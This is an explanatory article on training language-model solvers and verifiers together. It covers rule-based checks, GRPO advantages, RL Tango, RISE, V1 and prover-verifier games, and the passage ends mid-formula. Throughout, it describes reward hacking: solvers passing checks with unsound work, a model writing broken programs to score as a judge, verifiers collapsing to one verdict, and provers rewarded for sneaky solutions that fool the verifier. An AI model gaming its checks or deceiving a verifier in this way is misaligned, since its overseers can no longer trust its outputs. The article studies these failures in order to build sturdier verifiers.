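# Training solver and verifier models together, and how far rule-based checks can judge correctness

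## What are a solver, a verifier and a rule-based check?

A large language model can learn to solve problems by trial and error. The model, called the solver, writes several attempts at a problem. A verifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the solver so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Papers also call the solver the generator, prover, policy or coder. The verifier can be a program that applies fixed rules (a rule-based verifier) or another language model that has learned to judge attempts (a learned verifier). A rule-based check is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an output without any model's judgement. It might compare a final number with an answer key, run code against tests, or look for a required tag.

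Rule-based checks take little compute and need no human marker, which is largely why they are popular. It is harder to say how strongly passing a check indicates that a solution is right, and the answer depends on what "right" means.

### One problem, five solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets, and the answer in the key is 6. Suppose a solver writes the five solutions below, and a very simple verifier compares each final answer with the key character by character, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

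| Solution | Working | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 8 dozen, with a dozen taken as 10; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 |
| D | The same working as A | six | 0 |
| E | 4 × 2 = 8; 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | 2 | 0 |

A teacher would pass solutions A and D, but the verifier passes A and C. Solution C reaches 6 by accident, since its calculation uses neither the dozen nor the 16 people. The verifier fails D because the solver spelled the number out.

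### From reward to training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Until then, developers usually trained a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer, and rewarded the solver with its scores. *Tulu 3* replaces the reward model with a function v(x, y), which is 10 if the response y to a prompt x is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of v, minus a penalty that grows as the solver drifts from the model it started as.

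The word "correct" in that definition overstates what the program checks. For GSM8K, the function extracts the last number in the response and checks only whether it matches the answer key. Training with this check still raised the smaller Tulu model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported a larger gain on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. A model trained on rule-based rewards alone rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

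A reward still has to become a change in the model. Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the solver, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The solver writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm measures each reward against the group:

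A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the solution's advantage. When the reward covers the whole solution, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how much any one update can gain.

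For Beth's cookies, solutions A to E get rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Solutions A and C each get (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22. Solutions B, D and E each get (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. Training therefore pushes the solver towards "4 + 2 = 6" as hard as towards the proper derivation, and away from D as hard as from B, because the reward is all the formula uses from a solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also concludes from the mathematics that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

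Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to rare acceptances. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of the group, each accepted solution gets an advantage of √((1 − p) / p). In a group of 16, the number DeepSeek sampled per question for R1, an even split gives each accepted solution +1, while a single acceptance gets +3.87, the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. One mistaken acceptance can therefore have an outsized influence on a very hard problem, where most attempts fail. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions the solver gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Some later recipes leave the division out. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, only subtracts the mean, so a lone acceptance gets 0.94 and each accepted solution in an even split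 gets 0.5. It also discards any group whose rewards are all the same, because every advantage in that group is zero and the solver learns nothing from it.

### What different checks test

The most useful way to classify checks is by what they examine. A large group compares a final answer with an answer key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides this kind of verifier into three operations: extracting a piece of text, normalising it (by stripping spaces, for example), and comparing the result with the reference under some notion of equality. The comparison may be literal, numerical within a tolerance, or symbolic, where an algebra program determines whether two expressions are equal. Olmo's mathematics verifier uses the SymPy library for symbolic comparison. The verifier's designer chooses how to do each of the three operations, and each can go wrong separately.

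Code usually has no single right text to match, so the verifier runs the program on test cases. The Olmo team tried using either the share of tests passed or an all-or-nothing score as the reward. Passing shows only that the program behaves correctly on the tested inputs. Proof checkers such as Lean also work by execution, in a sense, but they give a much stronger guarantee because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows. That guarantee covers only the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and the statement may not capture the problem someone meant to pose.

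A surface check tests only a response's form, for example whether it has the required layout, stays within a length limit, or includes a call to a tool such as a calculator. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists accuracy, format and length rewards as the three usual types of rule-based reward. DeepSeek's own format reward required the solver to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. It was added to the accuracy reward with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right tags still earned some reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade proofs and multiplied its format reward by a reward for accurate scoring. A program checked that each grading contained a set phrase and a score in a box, and the model earned a reward only if the grading passed this check and the score was close to the one human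 experts had given.

If a user asks for exactly three paragraphs, a program can test whether the response meets that request by counting them. Both the Tulu and Olmo recipes include training on instructions of this kind, with a small function to check each constraint. If the user asks for a sound legal argument in three paragraphs, the count is only a surface check, because it doesn't test whether the argument is sound.

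Learned verifiers judge responses that rule-based checks can't. For general conversation, the Olmo recipe uses a language model to grade each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer if one exists. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates discriminative verifiers, which output a score, from generative ones, which write out a critique or verdict in words. Either type can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but both are models and make errors of their own.

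### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, such as Solution D above. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are the same number, but a program that compares strings may reject one when the answer key holds the other. V and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". Xin found that two configurations of a widely used checking library accept one half, written as a fraction in the typesetting language LaTeX, but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop.

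A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. One checker in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for rounded decimals, so when the key was 10,000 it also accepted 10,001. Xin could be certain that such cases were errors without asking anyone to judge them, because Xin made the test answers by rewriting the key in ways that must either preserve its value or change it.

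The two error rates have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that get through, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that do not. Neither is the chance that an accepted output is wrong, which depends also on how often the solver succeeds. Take a solver that is right on 10 attempts in 100, and a verifier that accepts all 10 along with 5% of the 90 wrong ones. It accepts 14.5 solutions on average, and nearly a third of them are wrong. With a solver that is right 90 times in 100, the same verifier's acceptances are wrong about once in 180. (Measured rates vary a great deal between verifiers and subjects.)

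Both definitions depend on the meaning of "correct", which Gupta and Joshi note is a choice. Solution C is a true positive if the designer wants only the right number, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### Well-formed, right answer, sound reasoning

It is easy to confuse three properties of an output: being well-formed, having a correct final answer, and having correct reasoning. An output is well-formed if it has the layout the check requires. Its reasoning is correct if each step follows and the steps lead to the answer. An output can have some of these properties without the others. Solution D has correct reasoning but is not well-formed, while solution C is well-formed and has the correct answer but no valid argument.

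In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured final-answer errors and reasoning errors separately on GSM8K. One model learned from its own solutions that reached the right final answer, and another learned by imitating human-written solutions. They got the final answer wrong on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems, respectively. People then read the working behind the correct answers and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The readers disagreed often enough that the size of this gap is quite uncertain, but checking only final answers would not have revealed it.

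A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong argument. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted examples of this from a small model trained on final-answer rewards into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They give the example of 16/64, where striking out both 6s leaves the correct answer, 1/4. Other solutions generalised from a few cases, or divided by a quantity without checking that it was not zero. In the type they call a miracle step, the working breaks down and the correct expression then appears without being derived.

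To find out where such answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers before the training on rewards began. The numbers are consistent with this but don't prove it. Stronger models still showed this flaw, but less often. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning, the flaw appeared in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025.

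Checking the final answer doesn't work for some tasks. A proof, for example, may not end in a number to compare, and the task asks for the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues give this as one of two basic limits of final-answer rewards. The other is that a correct answer can rest on flawed logic.

### Learned verifiers, and the trouble with a fixed one

Learned verifiers are older than RLVR. Cobbe and colleagues briefly trained a solver on GSM8K, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the key. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have.

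Two weaknesses were already visible. First, the labels came from final answers alone, so a solution like C counted as correct in the verifier's training data. Second, with one of the verifiers, accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to turn up in a wider search.

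Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the solver learns to produce more such solutions. Gaining reward by passing the check without doing the task is called reward hacking. DeepSeekMath (2024), which used a learned reward model, raised the related concern that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise an improved solver. Its remedy was to keep training the reward model on the solver's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

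For its later systems, DeepSeek instead favored rule-based checks over learned reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever they apply, on the grounds that rule-based validation is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For R1, the company avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them.

*RL Tango* (2025), which proposes training both models together, objects to both rules and frozen reward models because a verifier that never changes limits how far the solver can improve and is open to reward hacking when the solver's outputs shift. The objection applies differently to each. A frozen model learned from the outputs of an earlier solver and may misjudge those of a later one. A string comparison doesn't become outdated in this way, but it accepts "4 + 2 = 6" throughout training, and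 its reward carries no information about the working, however good the solver becomes. In Tango, the verifier learns alongside the solver and judges individual steps, but its own reward still depends on whether its verdict agrees with a rule-based check of the final answer.

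## How are a solver and a verifier trained together when the answers are known?

When a set of problems comes with an answer key, the same rule-based check can train both models. The solver learns to write solutions that pass, and the verifier learns to predict, without seeing the key, which solutions pass. Methods differ mainly in whether the verifier's judgements affect the solver's training.

An early method, *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), trained the solver and verifier separately. In each of three rounds, the solver wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, a check of the final answer or a set of tests labelled them, and the next solver learned by imitating the correct ones. V-STaR also used the wrong solutions, which earlier self-training methods had discarded. It paired each with a correct solution to the same problem and trained a verifier to prefer the correct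 one. At test time the verifier picked one solution out of 64. Spreading the sampling over three rounds worked better than drawing the same number of solutions from the first solver, probably because later solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot. Letting the verifier choose which correct solutions the next solver would imitate brought no substantial gain on the one task tested, writing short Python programs.

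### Two models taking turns

*RL Tango* makes the verifier's judgement of each step part of the solver's reward. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The solver starts from a version specialised in mathematics, and the verifier starts from the general version, which is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts.

Before joint training starts, the solver is trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to 113,000 problems and learns to put each step of its reasoning between tags. The verifier is trained alone for 40 updates to learn its output format and reach reasonable accuracy before its judgements are used to train the solver. The two then take turns, with three solver updates for every verifier update, because the solver learns more slowly.

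A solver update goes as follows:

1. The solver writes five solutions to each problem.
2. A rule compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, writes a short analysis of each step ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and then gives an overall verdict. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K or −1/K.
4. The algorithm turns the two kinds of reward into separate advantages and mixes them: A = (1 − α) × A_outcome + α × A_step.

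Dividing by K means a fully approved solution earns a total step reward of 1 whether it has four steps or twenty. Otherwise the solver could earn more by splitting its work into more steps. To get A_step, the algorithm normalises the rewards of all the steps in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later one, so tokens in different steps of the same solution can have different advantages.

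The mixing weight α starts at 0.1 when the underlying algorithm is GRPO and decays to 0.001. The idea is that step judgements help most while the solver is still exploring, and that a small weight later on leaves less to gain from exploiting the verifier's mistakes. The answer key therefore dominates throughout. The solution "4 + 2 = 6" to the problem of Beth's cookies had an outcome advantage of +1.22, which contributes about +1.10 even at the start of training, when its weight is 0.9. The step advantage, with a weight of 0.1, would have to be about −11 to cancel that. This is far more negative than one bad step would make it, so Tango's verifier can weaken the push towards this solution but can't reverse it.

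In a verifier update, the solver writes one solution to each problem and the verifier judges it five times. Each judgement earns 1 if its overall verdict matches the rule-based check's, plus 0.8 times a format score. The format score starts at 1 and drops for each requirement the verifier misses, such as analysing every step or matching the solution's step numbers. The reward doesn't check whether the step judgements are right. The team hopes that a verifier that learns to reach better overall verdicts through reasoning will also judge the steps better.

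The answer key therefore determines what counts as correct for both models, and if it is wrong, both learn the error. A verifier that rejects "4 + 2 = 6" loses its reward. The verifier can also reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, as an example in *RL Tango* shows. The problem asks how many integers n make a certain logarithmic expression a real number, and the solver answers 1000. The verifier's overall verdict is "incorrect", which is right and would earn the full reward. But its analysis confuses the range of log n with the range of n and arrives at 899, when the correct count is 901.

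### Why the verifier starts rejecting everything

Early in training the solver fails most problems, so a batch of 50 solutions might contain 5 correct and 45 wrong. A verifier that can't yet tell them apart will match the answer key 45 times out of 50 if it always answers "incorrect". Tango reports that with the ordinary GRPO advantage, the verifier quickly collapsed to this behavior.

GRPO also makes the collapse hard to undo. Each group contains five judgements of the same solution. If all five are "incorrect" and don't differ in format, they earn the same reward, so every advantage in the group is zero. This happens even with the 5 correct solutions, where the verdict is wrong. The verifier would have to answer "correct" by chance before training could reinforce that answer. Meanwhile, the solver gets poor guidance about its steps.

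To reduce this imbalance, the team multiplies each of the verifier's advantages by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of the same kind, correct or wrong. In the example, the weights are proportional to 1/√5 for correct solutions and 1/√45 for wrong ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. The 5 correct solutions then count as much as 15 wrong ones, so wrong solutions outweigh correct ones by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Dividing by the counts themselves would have made the two sides equal. The team uses a running average of the counts so that the weights don't change sharply from batch to batch.

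The weight only multiplies the advantage, so it has no effect on a group in which every advantage is zero. It can therefore affect training only while the verifier's answers still vary.

### What Tango gained

The team tested the solver on five sets of competition mathematics problems. After the imitation stage, it averaged 25.8%. From there, 200 updates of GRPO with only the rule-based reward raised the average to 37.0%, while 200 solver updates of Tango instead raised it to 46.1%. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, with Tango raising the average from 37.2% to 46.7% for one and from 37.1% to 46.9% for the other.

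The headline result is that accuracy on the 2025 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, which amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. About 70% of the gain in the GRPO average comes from three small competition sets, where the Tango solver got 11 more of the 100 problems right. The results on larger sets are more reassuring. Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 81.4%, and the average on four tests outside mathematics, covering logic, code, common sense and tables, rose from 57.6% to 61.1%.

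Tango reached GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 after 60 solver updates instead of 200. The verifier also has to be updated and writes an analysis of every solution, so the percentage saving in compute is smaller than the percentage reduction in solver updates.

The team tested Tango's verifier on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions annotated with where the reasoning goes wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Tango's verifier averaged 43.9, the best among models of its size and above the 32.6 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model. It beat the next best, Skywork's verifier at 42.1, on the two harder sets of problems but did worse on the two easier ones. General models with 32 and 70 billion parameters averaged higher, at 49.3 and 52.7, without special training as verifiers.

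The closest earlier method is PRIME (2025), by Cui and colleagues, which also updates a verifier during the solver's training and also needs only final-answer labels. Its verifier writes no analysis. It is a second language model, and its reward for a solution y to a problem x is

r(x, y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_φ is the probability the verifier gives to the solution, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets the scale. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and each term can serve as that token's reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a model trained this way on whole solutions yields rewards for the steps at no extra cost. PRIME, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, refits the verifier to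 the outcome labels of each new batch and combines its token rewards with the outcome reward.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises this kind of reward for a mismatch between training and use. Training fits only the total score for a whole solution to the label, but the method then uses scores from partway through the solution. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens would fit the label equally well. Tango has a milder version of this problem. It doesn't check its step judgements directly either, but it does make the verifier write an argument for each one. When Tango's team retrained PRIME from the same base model and data, PRIME averaged 44.8% on the mathematics problems, against 49.5% for Tango after 300 solver updates. On ProcessBench, a verifier from the PRIME team scored 35.1.

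### One model in both roles

A single model can act as both solver and verifier, which takes half the memory of using two models. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust, But Verify* with a method called RISE. They worried that models trained only to solve problems learn to check their answers only superficially. In one of their examples, a model looking for the smallest multiple of 30 with only the digits 0 and 2 answers 222. It then checks that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, but never checks whether it is divisible by 5.

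In RISE, a model writes solutions, and a rule scores each one 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no box. The same model then gets some of its solutions back, along with the scoring rule, and has to write a critique and predict the score. It earns a reward if its prediction exactly matches the rule's score. Each update trains the model on both the solutions and the critiques with their predicted scores. The team compared this with training on solutions alone, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and five sets of mathematics problems.

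| Model size | Solving, without RISE | Solving, with RISE | Verifying, without RISE | Verifying, with RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

RISE hardly changed how well the models solved problems, but it greatly raised their accuracy at verifying solutions. That accuracy can be misleading because a verifier can score well by giving every solution the same verdict, which is also why Tango's verifier collapsed. Without RISE, the smallest model solved 24.0% of the problems and judged 26.8% of its solutions correctly, about what it would get by approving everything. With RISE, it solved 24.4% and judged 74.5% correctly, but rejecting everything could have scored up to 75.6%. Much of the improvement could therefore be a change from approving too much to rejecting too much. The larger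 models give better evidence of real skill. The 7B model judged 69.2% correctly, when rejecting everything would have scored at most 57.1%.

The skill had some practical use. When each model wrote four solutions to a problem and took a vote, weighting the votes by its own verification scores added 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model.

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check its answers as part of its solution. The model makes an attempt, verifies it, and tries again if its verdict is "incorrect" or stops if it is "correct". The team first taught this pattern by imitation, with three to five thousand examples, and then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only the last answer, while the other rewarded every correct attempt and every verification that agreed with the answer key.

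Most of the gain came from the imitation stage. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7B Qwen model specialised in mathematics went from 35.6% to 59.3% through imitation, and then to 62.4% with the reward for the last answer or 62.0% with the reward for every attempt and check. Rewarding the checks raised the share of correct verdicts from 61.6% to 74.6%, compared with 66.5% under the simpler reward. But the model didn't solve more problems as a result, and the share of its wrong answers that it caught fell slightly, from 66.8% to 64.8%. Class imbalance may again be the reason, this time because most of the answers are right, so the model can agree with the key more often by approving more of them.

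### Does verifying teach solving, or solving teach verifying?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions, to see how each kind of training affects the other skill. They used the answer key to decide which judgements were right. To avoid the imbalance, they gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in every batch and dropped problems that the model never solved. This also keeps the verifier from scoring well by always answering "correct" later in training, when most solutions are correct.

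The table shows the average accuracy in solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| What the model trained on | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verifying only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every update | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verifying first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

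Models trained only to verify answers ended up about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. They also used far fewer tokens, with the 7B model averaging 1,152 per problem, compared with 4,458 for the 7B model trained on solving. Alternating between the two tasks gave the best average score at two of the three model sizes, though most of the differences in the table are a point or two. The improvement from training on verifying is also uneven. On the 2025 AIME, the 7B model scored 11.7% after training on verifying and 18.1% after training on solving.

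The effect was weaker in the other direction, from training on solving to accuracy as a judge. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a separate small model from DeepSeek. Training on solving left the 1.5B model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.0%, and lowered the 3B model's from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training on verifying raised them to 62.3% and 65.7%. So these two models got better at solving by training on verifying, but not the reverse. The 7B model was an exception that the team left out of its summary. Training on solving raised its accuracy as a judge from 64.5% to 68.8%, and training on verifying raised it to 69.5%.

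Chen and colleagues think practice at judging makes a model better at solving because the model learns to notice its own mistakes as it works. They had GPT-4.1 plant errors in half-finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the 7B models to finish them. The model trained on verifying recovered from the errors more often than the one trained on solving, which did little better than the untrained model. Ma and colleagues found that language models asked to verify a solution tend to solve the problem again and compare the answers. If Chen's models do this too, the improvement may also come simply from the practice at solving that verifying gives them.

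### Judging solutions in pairs

All of these verifiers judge one solution at a time. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this is needlessly hard because a model has no fixed scale for rating solutions. When they asked models to rate programs from 1 to 10, many programs got a 10. On one task, the judge gave full marks to 12 of 16 candidates, though only 4 of them were correct. V1 instead shows the model two solutions side by side and asks it to rate both.

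The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and, at the same time, to compare them in pairs. Tests determine whether each program is correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The model rates each program in the pair, and its rating is rescaled to a value v between 0 and 1. The score for each rating is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. The model's reward for the comparison is the average of the two scores.

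The cut-off at 0.2 is meant to prevent a collapse that the team calls the safe bet. Without it, a rating of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 whether or not the program is correct. A model that can't tell correct programs from wrong ones does no better on average by giving ratings near 0 or 1, and sometimes earns nothing, so it settles on 0.5 and its ratings carry no information. With the cut-off, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, and a rating of 0.9 earns 0.9 if the program is correct and nothing if it is wrong.

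The other collapse comes from using one model as both solver and judge. If the model trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, it can drift towards writing empty or trivially broken programs. These are easy to recognise as wrong, so the model earns a high reward as a judge while getting worse as a solver. The reward for solving doesn't stop this on hard problems, where an almost correct program and an empty one both earn 0. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training only on pairs with at least one correct program. An empty program can still appear in such a pair, but the model has to solve the problem at least once before it can earn anything by judging.

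Tango is less prone to this failure because its solver and verifier are separate models and the solver gets no share of the verifier's reward. Its solver could instead learn to write steps that the verifier approves whether or not they are correct. The shrinking α is meant to limit this risk.

V1 used equal numbers of samples to train the two models. For each problem, the ordinary solver wrote eight programs, and the joint model wrote four programs and four comparisons. The joint model's programs were still correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on another benchmark, CodeContests. When the model also had to choose the best of 16 programs, training it to compare pairs of programs beat training it to rate them one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points.

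### Does the verifier have to keep learning?

Tango's lead over GRPO doesn't show whether a verifier should learn alongside the solver, because the GRPO run had no learned verifier. Tango also beat a baseline with an outcome reward model, which scores a solution as a whole, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the two together either, because the type of feedback also differed.

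*RL Tango* ran a more direct test, freezing one model at a time. It used 1.5B models and a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, because a program can check every step. When both models were learning, the solver reached its highest accuracy and the verifier kept improving. When the solver was frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. When the verifier was frozen, the solver made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below a solver trained without any verifier. This is good evidence that a bad verifier can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence about fixed verifiers in general, because this one had only had a few dozen steps of imitation training, mostly to learn the output format. A well-trained verifier might have done much better when frozen.

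Experiments on two of the single-model methods tested whether verification practice needs solutions from the current model. For RISE, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's current solutions with ones from an earlier training run. Its accuracy as a verifier dropped significantly, but it solved problems about as well as before. Singh and colleagues used the untrained model to prepare all the solutions for comparison in advance, and the resulting model was worse at picking the best of its programs on all three benchmarks. Together with the result from V-STaR's three rounds, these findings suggest fairly consistently that a verifier gets better by practising on the current solver's mistakes. The evidence that the solver then improves because its verifier kept up is much weaker and comes mainly from the toy task.

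The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model in these experiments, used in V-STaR, had 13 billion parameters, and none trained with reinforcement learning had more than 8 billion. Most were Qwen models. When Ma and colleagues applied S2R to Llama 3.1 8B instead, its average score rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The imitation stage contributed 0.1 points, far less than it had for the Qwen mathematics model.

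Nearly all the training was on mathematics or on programs with tests, where a rule can easily label each solution. What a verifier learns from these problems may not carry over to other kinds. Ma and colleagues tested their mathematics model on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 61.6% of the problems, up from 58.1%, but it detected only 29% of its own wrong answers, down from 32%.

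## What changes when one model is rewarded for fooling the verifier?

Prover-verifier games reward one model for producing wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, much as a model can be rewarded for writing tests that break another model's code. This provokes reward hacking during training so that the verifier can learn from those outputs to resist it.

### Proofs that a weaker verifier can check

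The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it can't trust. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this into a way of training two neural networks. The networks face a yes-or-no question. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says "yes", whether or not that is right. The aim is a verifier with two properties:

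- **Completeness:** if the right answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is "no", no prover can get the verifier to say "yes".

Soundness rules out false positives whatever the prover sends. Completeness is a weaker guarantee, because it requires only that a good enough prover can avoid false negatives.

In one experiment, the networks received 10 × 10 grids of red and blue squares, each with a plus sign three squares wide somewhere in it. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could process only part of the image, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier examined the patch and answered "no". The verifier could use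 the prover's messages without trusting them because it could check what was at the coordinates.

High accuracy during training wouldn't prove that the verifier had learned to do this. It might have learned to rely on some irrelevant feature that differs between messages for true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and strengthened the attack, either by training the prover further or by searching directly for the messages most likely to produce a "yes". The verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. They also trained a verifier with a cooperative prover, which earned reward when the verifier was right. Under the same attacks, that verifier accepted every false claim.

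### Why the verifier has to commit first

These results depend on the order of play. A "move" here means choosing a strategy, which for a neural network means choosing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings of the prover's move, the verifier's move and the revealing of the problem.

If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem. It then gets the answer right without learning to check anything.

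If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time, and the verifier can't work it out alone. If the messages are uninformative, the verifier can do no better than p = 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to give p = 0.9 when the right answer is "yes" and p = 0.1 when it is "no", the prover's average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood the zone", after the disinformation tactic.

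If the verifier commits to a rule before the problem appears, that rule has to hold up when the prover responds to it. A verifier that accepts any coordinates will be wrong half the time. If it accepts only when it finds a blue plus at the coordinates, the prover can do no better than send the right ones. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader picks its strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as possible. Anil and colleagues proved that, for this ordering, reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

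When the prover and verifier move at the same time, the good outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover. The experiments still aimed for an equilibrium of this simultaneous game, using ordinary alternating updates, because calculating how a second mover will respond to the first takes a lot of computation. The attacks on the frozen verifier then tested whether training had found the good equilibrium.

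The proof also has a narrow scope. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that the link between equilibrium and soundness can fail when the prover is allowed to choose its single message at random. They restored it with a protocol that allows several rounds of messages and scores both sides on their worst case instead of their average. They tested the protocol on the task of judging whether Python programs met their descriptions, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone, but some of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs, and a change to its training that corrected this also made it much more accurate.

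### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their verifier judges written solutions to grade-school math problems. Depending on its prompt, a single solver plays either a helpful role, in which it should convince the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it should do so with wrong ones.

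Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to a problem x. Let c be 1 if a solution's final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and let v be the verifier's score for the solution, between 0 and 1. The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems and l is a loss that is smallest when the score equals the label. The solver's utility is

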